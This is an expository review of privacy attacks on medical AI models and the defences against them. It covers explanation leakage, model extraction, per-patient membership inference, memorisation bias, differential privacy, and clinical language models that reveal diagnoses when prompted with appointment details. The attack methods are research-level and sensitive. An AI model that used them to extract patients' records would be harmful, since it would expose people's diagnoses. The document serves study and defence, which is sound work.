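In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) compare 25 attacks that use explanations. They stress that some attacks expose the patients in the training data while others expose the person whose prediction is being explained, a distinction the early work largely missed.

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, can reveal a patient's measurements. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose a letter about a patient's heart score omits the measurements but says that cholesterol added 0.75 points. If the coefficient is 0.5, the patient's cholesterol is 1.5 mmol/L above average. If the average is 5.5 mmol/L, theirs is 7 mmol/L. An employer who sees the letter and knows the coefficient and average can do this calculation even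 if the patient was never in the training data.

Toma and Kikuchi proved that an attacker can recover the inputs to a linear regression exactly if the Shapley values are exact. For more complicated models, Luo and colleagues had the attacker first submit their own records to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then use that relationship to recover the inputs behind someone else's explanation. They tested this attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and the inputs that mattered most to the model were the easiest to recover.

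A model's explanations may reveal a sensitive fact even when that fact was left out of the model. Duddu and Boutet could infer race or sex from the explanations of models that had never received either attribute, because other inputs were correlated with it.

Explanations can also expose the model itself. For the 60-year-old whose heart risk is 25%, a gradient explanation would be 0.15, 0.056 and 0.094. Dividing each number by p(1 − p), which is 0.1875, gives 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, so one query reveals all the coefficients, compared with four queries without the explanation. Milli and colleagues found a similar reduction for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Building a copy that was 95% accurate took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. Keeping the formula secret therefore gives a hospital little protection if it releases gradients, because an attacker can copy the model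 and use the copy as they would a published one.

### Counterfactuals and stronger membership attacks

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the result, such as "with a blood pressure of 130, you would have been low risk". Some methods use a real training record as the counterfactual, which exposes that patient directly. Others generate an artificial record, but the size of the change can still hint at whether the patient receiving the explanation was in the training data. Training pushes the boundary between "high risk" and "low risk" away from the training records, so patients in the training data may need a larger change to cross it.

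In practice, the strength of this signal varies. On loan data, Pawelczyk and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.679 and identified about 5% of the members when they limited false alarms to 1% of non-members. In several tests on diabetes data, the attack performed about as well as guessing.

Attacks on feature-based explanations have improved more. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) still uses variance but replaces the single threshold with a separate test for each record. The attacker trains some models with the record and some without it, then checks which group's explanations the real one resembles. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUC only from 0.56 to 0.61. But with false alarms limited to 1%, the share of members identified rose from 1.1% to 12%, so the attacker can now be fairly confident about some individuals.

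LIME and SmoothGrad can also help reveal which pictures a model was trained on. Liu and colleagues used explanations to find the most important parts of a picture, altered those parts, and measured how the model's confidence fell. It tended to fall faster for training pictures. With seven explanation methods, including these two, the attack had an AUC of about 0.92 to 0.93 on CIFAR-100. Oksuz and colleagues point out that the explanations account for only part of this success, because a version that altered the pictures without using explanations also beat older attacks.

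Most of these stronger attacks used photographs of animals, vehicles and traffic signs. These attacks show what is possible with overfitted models, but they are weak evidence about how many patients a well-trained hospital model would expose.

### Noisy explanations

The obvious defence is to make the explanation less precise. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods. For methods with adjustable settings, they searched for settings that leak less. For the others, they capped extreme values, set weak ones to zero and added random noise. They report that these changes reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of utility below 3.3%.

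The second figure offers limited reassurance because Ben Hmida and colleagues measured utility by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, not by how well it describes the model. An explanation that always gave the same three numbers would score perfectly but be useless to a doctor. They considered a measure of faithfulness but dropped it because it was inconsistent across methods.

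Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, did measure faithfulness. They changed the training instead, penalising the model when its predictions shifted sharply after the most important pixels were masked. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the accuracy of attacks like Liu and colleagues' from about 85% to about 59%, and the model's own accuracy from 48% to 42%. Across the data sets, the correlation between the pixels' importance in the explanations and their actual effect on the output fell from between 0.02 and 0.11 to between −0.07 and 0.04. The explanations were not very faithful before the change, and afterwards their pixel rankings were almost meaningless. Sharma and colleagues argue that the explanations still highlight the right objects, which may be enough for a layperson but not for a doctor checking whether a model relies on bone density.

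Adding noise to the explanations also has no effect on an attacker who can query the model and run LIME themselves. Liu and colleagues' attack still had an AUC of at least 0.87 when the predictions were noisy but the explanations were exact.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy protects patients whose records were used for training more fundamentally, because the privacy guarantee of a model trained this way also covers any explanation calculated only from that model. It does not cover an explanation method that uses the training records again.

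*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that used brain-wave recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open. The paper's counterfactual method builds its explanations from similar real records.

| ε | Accuracy of the model | Attack accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 96% | 58% | 77% |
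| 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

At ε = 3, the model lost nine points of accuracy, and an attacker with counterfactuals did as well as they would have without the protection. A likely reason is that the method uses real records, though Ezzeddine and colleagues did not test this. The size of the jump is hard to interpret because an attack that is right 27% of the time is worse than tossing a coin.

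The loss of accuracy from private training varies widely. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, private training at ε = 100 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48% to 14%. Huang and colleagues used private training only to adapt large models that had already learned from other pictures. They report that attacks became much weaker and accuracy stayed high. Hospitals with few patients would probably do better with the second approach, if a suitable starting model exists. Allana and colleagues add that private training can make explanations less faithful, especially for minorities. Private training also doesn't protect the patient whose cholesterol the employer worked out from the letter.

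### Altered and synthetic patients

When an explanation shows an example case, the hospital can alter that case to hide the patient's identity. In *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, Montenegro and Cardoso (2023) train a network to separate the features of an image that identify the patient from those that show the disease, then replace the identity with an invented one. Other researchers generate entirely synthetic images and discard any that look too much like a training image.

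According to Allana and colleagues, such methods come with no proof that the patient is unrecognisable. They also weaken the explanation. A doctor who looks at a real past case can ask what treatment the patient had and how it went, but an invented patient has no history. The doctor also cannot tell whether the network removed a faint sign of disease along with the patient's identity.

With tables of measurements, the hospital can describe a group instead of a person. In the readmission example, the screen could show "five women in their forties who spent 5 to 10 days in hospital, of whom three were readmitted". This is an application of k-anonymity, which requires each record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. Berning and colleagues found that it protects people effectively only where the data are dense, as they are for common kinds of patient. A four-year-old among thousands of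 elderly diabetics has no similar patients to be grouped with, so the hospital could hide the child only by making the group too broad to explain anything.

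## Diagnostic models that remember individual patients

*Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured how well membership inference on medical models worked for each patient separately. For some patients the attack was almost always right, even where the average was close to chance. Earlier researchers had averaged the results over all the patients in a data set, so the attack had seemed to work little better than guessing.

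### Testing a model one patient at a time

The team attacked models based on seven real clinical datasets, including medical images, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and electronic health records. One dataset contained 21,799 electrocardiograms and another 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

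Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, but any competent model will also be confident about an easy X-ray. The attacker therefore trains comparison models on similar data without the patient's record, runs the record through them and the hospital's model, and compares the predicted probabilities. If the hospital's model is much more confident than the others, the record was probably in its training data.

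In an invented example, a hospital trains a model to recognise pneumonia from the X-rays of 1,000 patients, one of whom has his heart on the right side of his chest. Models trained without his X-ray typically give the correct diagnosis a probability of 27%, which is a score of −1 before conversion to a probability. Models trained with it typically give 95%, a score of 3. For each of the other 999 patients, including the patient's own X-ray in training raises the typical score only from 1 to 1.05.

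Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, reproduce the audit's formula for one patient's exposure:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ_in and μ_out are the average scores from models trained with and without the record, σ_in and σ_out are the standard deviations, which measure how much those scores vary between models, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. The result is the probability that a model trained with the record scores it higher than a model trained without it. If both standard deviations are 1, the man's AUC is Φ(4 / √2), or 0.998.

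| | Typical score without the record | Typical score with it | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 999 other patients | 1 | 1.05 | 0.514 |
| The man with his heart on the right | −1 | 3 | 0.998 |
| Average of all 1,000 | | | 0.515 |

A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that its model was safe, because the man's near-certain exposure raises the average by only about 0.0005. In a data set of 100,000 patients, nobody would notice the increase.

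*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) also shows that a program can pass the usual privacy tests while leaving one person with no privacy. Its example is a deliberately absurd program that outputs 1 if one particular person is in the training data and 0 otherwise. The program does better on the tests the more people the tester includes. Real models can be nearly as uneven. In an experiment with ordinary photographs, an attack that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the photographs outside the training data caught 4% of those in it on average, but it caught the most exposed one 99.9% of the time.

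Individual estimates can also be too high. Researchers usually train their comparison models on random samples from one fixed collection of records. If each sample contains half of the collection, the samples overlap heavily, and the models vary less than they would if each had trained on new patients. Jälkö and colleagues show that the measured variance is then only about half the true variance. By the formula above, a patient with a true AUC of 0.80 would appear to have one of 0.88. They found this inflation in both pathology images and census records, and a simple correction removed much of it. The error can only exaggerate exposure that already exists, because the AUC stays at 0.5 if the patient's record does not change the model's average score.

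### Which patients are most exposed

The audit found that patients were more exposed if they belonged to a group with few members in the training data, whether the group was defined by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol. Knolle told Physics World that patients from under-represented minorities tend to be over-represented among the 1% at greatest risk.

How easily a patient can be recognised seems to depend on how unusual their record is in that particular data set. In a collection of mostly male patients, women's records would be unusual. The result for imaging protocols suggests that a patient may be easier to recognise simply because the hospital used an uncommon scanner setting.

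The number of highly exposed patients also rose substantially with model capacity. Larger models can store more detail about individuals, and hospitals often want them because they perform better. A hospital that replaces a model with a larger one therefore cannot rely on the old model's privacy test, even if the training records are the same.

The harm from exposure depends on whose records the developers used, and an HIV clinic's records are an extreme case. Ben Glocker, a computer scientist who co-wrote the audit, told Ntumba, who reported on the study for Imperial College London, that knowing a patient's records were used may reveal little if the model was trained on a broad population.

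### What an attacker must already have

According to TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an account by the Technical University of Munich, an attacker needs three things:

1. Access to the model, for example through a hospital network.
2. The record of the person in question, perhaps from an earlier data theft.
3. Computers and comparison models based on the same type of data.

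The test compares only predicted probabilities, so the attacker doesn't need the model's parameters. Publishing the model file would give everyone the first item on the list.

Even with the second item, an attacker can still learn something sensitive, because the fact that a record was in the training data can be more sensitive than the record itself. TUM's example is a model that uses blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. LORIS is a similar model, though the attack on it recognised whole cohorts, not individuals. A routine blood test does not show that someone has cancer, but an attacker who can tell that the result was in this model's training data can infer that the person probably has or had cancer. Knolle imagines an insurer that obtains this information years after a patient's recovery and charges a higher premium without saying why.

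Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that such attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions. One of their reasons is that most people are not in any given training set, so even a small rate of false alarms can produce more wrong accusations than right ones. They measure this by the share of flagged people who really are members:

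precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the probability, before the attack, that the person is in the training data. TPR is the share of members the attack flags, and FPR is the share of non-members it flags. Jebreel and colleagues set p at 10% and take an attack seriously only if its precision is at least 95%.

Jebreel and colleagues are right about 999 of the 1,000 patients in the pneumonia example, but the man with his heart on the right has good reason to worry. Suppose the attacker sets a separate threshold for each patient, so that only 1 in 1,000 models trained without that patient would trigger a false alarm. For an ordinary patient, the attack would detect membership 0.12% of the time, and a positive result would raise the attacker's confidence that the patient was in the training data from 10% to 12%. For the man with his heart on the right, the attack would detect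 membership 82% of the time, and a positive result would raise that confidence from 10% to 99%, or from 1% to 89%.

Jebreel and colleagues also argue that an attacker cannot be certain of a confidential fact unless the training data cover the whole population, because several people could share the details the attacker knows. Certainty is a demanding standard, since an insurer can raise a premium on a strong suspicion. They also accept that revealing someone's membership in the records of an addiction programme could itself be a privacy violation. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) makes a narrower and more persuasive point about health-record models. It takes into account how much an attacker had to know beforehand, and does not count every detected membership as a privacy risk.

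### When patients return to a model that knows them

Memorisation can harm patients even if nobody attacks the model. Hospitals often use a model on the population that supplied its training data. For example, Germany's national breast-screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it serves, and women return for screening at regular intervals.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, tested what happens to such patients. They used four data sets from American hospitals: two of electrocardiograms, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency-department records. The largest had 10.5 million electrocardiograms from 1.8 million people. The experiment had three steps:

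1. Divide each returning patient's records into earlier and later ones.
2. Train 200 models per data set, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. For every patient, 100 models have then seen their past records and 100 have not.
3. Give all 200 models the patient's later records, which none of them has seen, and test whether the two groups' predictions differ.

In all four data sets, some predictions on later records differed significantly between the groups. The differences were small on average, but a few exceeded 70 percentage points. As a check, the researchers divided the 200 models at random and found no significant difference for any record. The effect became rarer and weaker with time, though they still detected it in some electrocardiograms recorded more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

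The predictions shifted towards the patient's old state of health. In the paper's illustration, a woman whose three earlier electrocardiograms were normal comes back with a heart attack. A model trained on those normal electrocardiograms gives the heart attack a much lower probability than a model that wasn't. If the hospital's alarm threshold were 50%, a drop from 60% to 40% would mean a missed diagnosis.

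The researchers simulated such diagnoses. When patients returned with a new condition, models that had seen their past records had lower sensitivity, meaning they detected the condition less often. When patients returned in unchanged health, the same models had higher sensitivity and gave fewer false alarms. Most returning patients are probably in the second group, so an ordinary trial could overstate the model's performance and hide the missed diagnoses. The usual accuracy test missed the asthma error in the pneumonia project in a similar way.

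The study doesn't establish how often this would happen in a hospital. Knolle and colleagues call the number of missed diagnoses modest. They split the records to include more new conditions than usual, and measured the loss of sensitivity only on later records where they had already detected memorisation. They also tested the models without doctors, who might catch some errors or might follow a wrong prediction, as the clinicians did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

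### Which kinds of model remember most

The researchers used the emergency-department records to compare three kinds of model that predict outcomes such as hospital admission from 64 inputs. The table shows the share of records for which the prediction changed significantly when the model had been trained on the patient's past records.

| Model | AUC on new patients | Past records affected | Later records affected | Largest change on a later record |
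|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.834 | 93.53% | 2.25% | 16.7 points |
| Tabular neural network | 0.834 | 3.61% | 0.12% | 10.2 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.77% | 0.04% | 1.2 points |

The random forest affected far more records than the neural network, although the two were equally accurate and the network had 3.8 million parameters. Capacity is therefore not the only factor. The forest probably affected more records because each of its trees sorts patients into groups as small as four and predicts from their outcomes. In a group of four, one patient can change the tree's prediction by about a quarter.

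With 100 models on each side, the researchers could detect very small differences. An attacker normally has only one hospital model to examine, so the 93.53% does not mean that an attacker could identify nearly all of the patients. But membership inference exploits these same changes in confidence, so anyone releasing a random forest should first audit it patient by patient.

The computation required would not deter an attacker who already had similar records. Jebreel and colleagues class any attack that requires two or more extra models as computationally demanding, but the researchers trained all their forests and regressions in about four processor-hours.

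Logistic regression, the easiest of the three models to interpret, retained the least information about individual patients, and using it lowered AUC by less than 0.01. In the LORIS experiments a regression leaked more than a neural network, but those attacks targeted whole cohorts, so the two results are compatible. A hospital that wants to protect individuals could reasonably choose a regression here, which its doctors could also interpret.

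### Recognising contributors without exposing them

The simplest way to prevent memorisation bias would be to avoid using a model on patients whose records helped train it. But the hospital would have to identify those patients, which de-identification is meant to prevent, and patients seldom know which models used their data.

The people who keep the training data could send hospitals a list of the patients whose records it includes. This disclosure matters little if the only reader is a doctor who can already open the patient's full file. But if an addiction clinic's records helped to train a model that other hospitals use, staff at those hospitals would learn from the list who had attended the clinic. They could also infer this without the list if the software refused to analyse one patient's scan.

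Knolle and colleagues consider having the hospital use membership inference to flag patients whom the model seems to remember. This would take a lot of computing and leave any patient it missed unprotected. Excluding people whose data trained the model also denies them any benefit it offers. If developers eventually train on nearly everyone, hospitals will have few patients left to use the model for.

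A hospital that trains a model on its own patients might avoid the list by training one model on patients with odd patient numbers and another on those with even numbers, then diagnosing each patient with the model trained on the other half. No patient would be diagnosed by a model trained on their own records, and the choice of model would not reveal who had contributed. However, each model would learn from only half of the patients, and an outsider could still attack either one. The study did not test this arrangement.

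### What restricting access can achieve

The audit recommends that developers assess the risk to each patient before they release a model. It also recommends strict access control, according to Nature Asia's *Health sciences* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher. The two proposals are compatible, because a developer or an approved auditor can test the model against its training records without making the model or the records public.

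Access control makes membership inference harder because the attacker first needs access to the model. It offers less protection from hospital staff, or from someone who has already broken into the hospital's network. It has no effect on memorisation bias, which happens when an authorised doctor uses the model as intended, so keeping the model entirely secret would not make the returning woman with a heart attack any safer.

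### What differential privacy costs in medical imaging

Differential privacy can address both problems because it limits what the model retains. Physics World reports that it weakens the attacks while maintaining diagnostic accuracy. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues found on three imaging tasks that whether it does both depends on the value of ε and on the data.

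In the table, the scores for radiology images and skin lesions measure how well predictions correlate with the truth, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The liver and tumour scores measure how much the model's outline overlaps with the correct one.

| ε | Radiology images | Skin lesions | Outline of the liver | Outline of liver tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 16% | 43% | 1% |
| 8 | 69% | 37% | 75% | 3% |
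| 20 (32 for radiology images) | 70% | 43% | 79% | 6% |
| 1 billion (1 trillion for radiology images) | 71% | 52% | 91% | 30% |
| No privacy | 72% | 52% | 92% | 28% |

On the large collection of radiology images, even ε = 1 preserved about 90% of the ordinary model's score. On the two smaller data sets, the same setting made the models nearly useless. For example, a tumour outline overlapped the real tumour by 1%, which is too little for a surgeon to use.

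Accuracy recovered fully, or almost fully, only when ε reached a billion or more. The mathematical guarantee is meaningless at that level, but Ziller and colleagues found that the small amount of noise still stopped an attack that reconstructs training images. The attack applies when several hospitals train a model together and a malicious central server reconstructs their images from the updates they send. Without noise, the server could reconstruct nearly all the images.

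This is a good reason to add a little noise, but not evidence that doing so stops membership inference. Ziller and colleagues say stricter settings remain relevant where a hospital needs that protection. They considered the need unusual and called membership inference "arguably of very low practical relevance", since an attacker must already hold the record. Two of them, Daniel Rueckert and Georgios Kaissis, were later senior authors on the audit, and Rueckert told TUM that the danger it revealed was "not a tolerable risk". The audit gives hospitals reason to take membership inference more seriously than the earlier paper did, but hospitals that do so cannot rely on the small amount of noise that barely reduces accuracy.

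Ziller and colleagues trained all their models from scratch. Huang and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from other images, which can considerably reduce the performance lost to privacy protection. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compared five starting points on 591,884 chest X-rays from five data sets. The table gives the average AUC.

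| What the model had learned from beforehand | Without privacy | With ε of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Photographs with labels | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Web images without labels | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Other chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Other chest X-rays, without differential privacy | 0.87 | 0.82 |

With the best starting point, strict privacy lowered the AUC by only about 0.05. But that starting point was a model trained on 153,255 X-rays of other patients without privacy protection. Protecting them as well reduced the final AUC to 0.77. A hospital that downloads such a model may therefore protect its own patients while leaving the patients in the original training data unprotected.

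Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues protected each X-ray separately, so the guarantee is weaker for a patient who has several. This weakness appeared in practice in the memorisation study, where the researchers protected each electrocardiogram separately and a substantial share of later records still showed memorisation bias at ε = 1. In one data set, patients had more than three training records on average, so the guarantee for a typical patient was closer to ε = 3.

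When the researchers protected each patient as a whole, the bias almost disappeared. In that data set, they found no affected later records at ε = 1, 10 or 100, and only two at ε = 1,000. A fairly loose setting may therefore prevent misdiagnoses of this kind, but it would not necessarily stop an attacker who has a patient's old record. At ε = 1,000, the researchers still detected memorisation of 74,070 past records. On the largest data set, they detected no memorisation of past or later records at any of the four settings.

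The comparison is imperfect because, to protect whole patients, the researchers kept only each person's most recent training record, which reduced one data set from 475,512 records to 146,332. They acknowledge that the missing data caused part of the loss of accuracy, and that better methods could probably avoid some of that loss.

Limiting memorisation could still make predictions worse for the unusual patients whom the audit found most exposed. Research by Feldman and Zhang, which Knolle and colleagues cite, suggests that models must memorise some rare cases to reach their best accuracy, because they have too few similar cases to learn a general pattern from.

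Evidence on how private training affects fairness between groups of patients is limited. In *Private, fair and accurate* (2023), a study of medical images, private training lowered accuracy but largely did not increase discrimination by age, sex or other illnesses. However, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, found that most studies measure fairness at only one level of privacy. A hospital that chooses a stricter level would have to check the model's accuracy for each group of patients itself.

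## Models trained on health records and clinical notes

A diagnostic model outputs only a few probabilities, so an attacker normally needs a patient's record already to test whether the model has memorised it. A generative model trained on patient records outputs records, so if it has memorised a patient's record, it may reveal part of that patient's history to someone who has never seen it. Publishing a generative model's parameters could therefore do more harm than publishing a diagnostic model's.

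### How a model could repeat a patient's record

Some of these models learn from doctors' notes, and others from coded records, the lists of standard codes that hospitals keep for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. Ellershaw explains in a poster about Foresight, a model of English patients' histories, that developers can turn a coded history into a sequence of tokens and train a model to predict the next token. The model can then continue a history the way a language model continues a sentence.

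A model trained on health records should use medical knowledge to predict tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. It should not predict tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain just because the training data included that patient's tuberculosis diagnosis, since this would reveal private information.

A model is likely to repeat a long passage word for word only if it gives every correct token a high probability. If it picks 30 tokens at random according to its own probabilities, and the correct token has a 50% probability each time, the chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. At 99% per token, the chance is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. A 30-token match is therefore almost never luck, but it does not prove that the model memorised a particular patient's notes, because the passage could be a stock phrase found in thousands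 of them.

### Six tests on a model of coded records

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues designed six tests and tried them on EHRMamba2, a model that generates coded patient histories and whose design is published. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Researchers can obtain these records, so the team knew which patients were in the training data. The tests assume an attacker with black-box access.

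| Test | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Gave the model part of a patient's history and compared the next 100 codes with the real ones | More context brought the model closer, but the best matches were mostly routine blood tests with normal results |
| Sensitivity | Removed every code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis and checked whether the model produced the diagnosis anyway | Close to chance from age alone, better with more context |
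| Probing | Trained a classifier to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's internal summaries of patients | About chance |
| Membership | Compared the model's confidence on records inside and outside the training data | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Changed the patient's age in prompts that had produced a sensitive diagnosis | In the two main examples, similar predictions at nearby ages |
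| Subgroups | Entered an age and a code that occurs only once in the training data | Two worrying cases, both with codes that point to the sensitive diagnosis anyway |

The sensitivity test shows most clearly what an attacker would need to know. The table shows its AUC for three groups of diagnoses.

| What the attacker enters | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
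| Age | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| First 10 codes of the record | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Many patients share the same age, so a model given only a patient's age can predict only something like the average for people that old. A set of fifty codes, which may fit just one patient, gives the model more evidence to reason from but also more to match against a record it has memorised, and the AUC does not show whether a prediction came from reasoning or memory.

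The researchers also had the model continue each history many times, and flagged a patient if the sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. They flagged nobody when they gave the model only age. With 50 codes, they flagged 202 patients for mental illness, and 72% of those flags were correct, but they found only 11% of the patients who had a mental illness.

One flagged patient had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which a doctor might also have suspected. Another was a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short emergency department visit, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues count this as a failure because the prompt didn't mention alcohol. But drinking is a common cause of falls, and the model may have learned that association.

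The perturbation test is meant to settle such cases. If a prediction disappears when the researchers change the patient's age slightly, the model has probably memorised that patient. A prediction that stays the same doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model could identify a patient by a rare combination of codes and give the same answer at any age. Comparing the model with one trained without the patient, as Knolle and colleagues did for diagnostic models, would be more convincing.

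These results are mildly reassuring about letting people query this model, especially since an attacker who has 50 codes already has a good part of the record. They are weaker evidence that publishing its parameters would be safe, because none of the tests used the parameters.

### What someone could do with an appointment reminder

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, got much more alarming results from a model trained on notes. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of 192 small American family practices. The notes still contained names and dates. To study the worst case, they chose only patients with at least one of six sensitive entries in their history: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion.

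They then imagined attackers who know progressively more about a patient. For each attacker, they had the model write a note about the patient and used another language model to judge whether the note disclosed the diagnosis. The table shows the AUC for patients in the training data.

| What the attacker knows | Average of all six | Abortion | HIV | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
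| The same, plus the name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus some medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus the reason for the visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| The same, plus the story of the current illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The big jump comes when the attacker knows the details of the last appointment, as a billing clerk, a relative or anyone who finds an appointment reminder might. In the training notes, these details come just before the medical content, so entering them gives the model the opening of a note from its training data, which it then continues. The researchers used a different format for the first three attackers, which may explain part of the jump.

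Copying followed a similar pattern. When the attacker had only public facts, an average of 4.8% of each generated note matched the patient's real notes word for word in runs of at least 30 tokens. This rose to 85.6% when the attacker had everything in the last row. When the attacker had only the details of one appointment, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one copied passage, and each of these notes drew on an average of 2.8 real notes, including some from other visits.

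But copying is a poor measure of harm. With the appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates, such as a standard list of symptoms the patient does not have. About 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. A model can also disclose a diagnosis without copying, for example by mentioning HIV drugs in a new sentence. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore measure copying and disclosure separately.

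Doctors often paste text from an old note into a new one, which probably makes the problem worse because language models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Of the copied passages that were both medically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

To tell whether the model had memorized diagnoses or was guessing them, the researchers compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. For each diagnosis they picked 400 people, half from the training data and half from outside it, and matched the two groups on age, sex and number of notes. About half of each group had the diagnosis. Given only public facts, the model did no better on the training patients. Given the appointment details as well, its AUC was higher for the training patients by 0.22 on average, and by 0.32 for HIV. This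 is stronger evidence of memorization than a test that changes a patient's age, because the patients outside the training data show how well the model could have guessed anyway.

The AUC excludes generated notes that never mention the diagnosis, which were about two-thirds of the notes for abortion and HIV. When the model disclosed an abortion based on appointment details, it was right 98% of the time, but half of the test patients had had an abortion, compared with 7.7% of patients in the whole training set. With the same error rates, a disclosure about a patient from the whole training set would be right about 80% of the time, which is still more than enough for an abusive partner to act on.

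Earlier experiments had found less to worry about. In 2021 Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on hospital notes and then tried to recover patients' names and conditions from it, but their simple probes recovered nothing meaningful. The newer model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested is much larger and writes whole notes, so the old result is weak evidence about it. Ronaghi and colleagues do not generalise from their own result either, since they tested one model on one collection of notes, and that model had not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

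### What de-identification does and does not prevent

De-identification would have made this attack much harder, because the appointment details would have matched nothing in notes without names, birth dates or visit dates. But software that removes identifiers from free text misses some of them, and the rest of a note can still identify someone, since a small town may have only one retired vet with three sons and a kidney transplant.

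De-identification also doesn't hide who was in the training data. In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 8,066 de-identified hospital discharge summaries to assign diagnosis codes, then attacked it to find out which notes it was trained on. Their hypothetical attacker obtains a patient's note, removes the identifiers to match the training data, and runs it through the model. The attack had an AUC of 0.79 and flagged notes from the training data at a rate 47 percentage points higher than it flagged other notes.

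Sarkar and colleagues found that shortening the notes did little to protect privacy. Cutting the maximum length from 4,000 tokens to 1,500 lowered the attack's AUC only to 0.76, and it lowered the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it assigned codes, from 0.71 to 0.65. They also had GPT-3.5 write artificial notes from key phrases in the real ones. Artificial notes that were nearly as useful for training as real notes had similar privacy problems.

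The result shows that de-identified notes leave a trace in a model, but because this model only assigned codes, it doesn't show that a model will reproduce them. The trace can be faint. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) studied Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patients' records. They tried to distinguish 10,000 question-and-answer pairs in its training data from 10,000 others, and got an AUC of 0.54. At a false alarm rate of 1%, they identified only 1.5% of the training examples. Rewording the questions made almost no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text.

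Nemecek and colleagues call this partial resistance, which seems fair for the attacks they tried. But they used no comparison models, and comparison models made the audit of diagnostic models so effective at identifying exposed individuals. They also cite a 2021 study by Jagannatha and colleagues that found leakage of up to 7% in models trained on clinical notes. Larger models that write text leaked more than smaller ones that fill in gaps.

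*Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which privacy attacks on general language models had AUCs from about 0.5 to 0.9. It attributes the range mainly to how the models were trained. Large models trained on large, varied collections of text reveal little about any one document, while models fine-tuned on a small, uniform collection reveal more. Hospital models are often fine-tuned in this way, so a low AUC for a general-purpose chatbot is not good evidence that a hospital's own model is safe.

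### Foresight, a model that stayed inside the NHS

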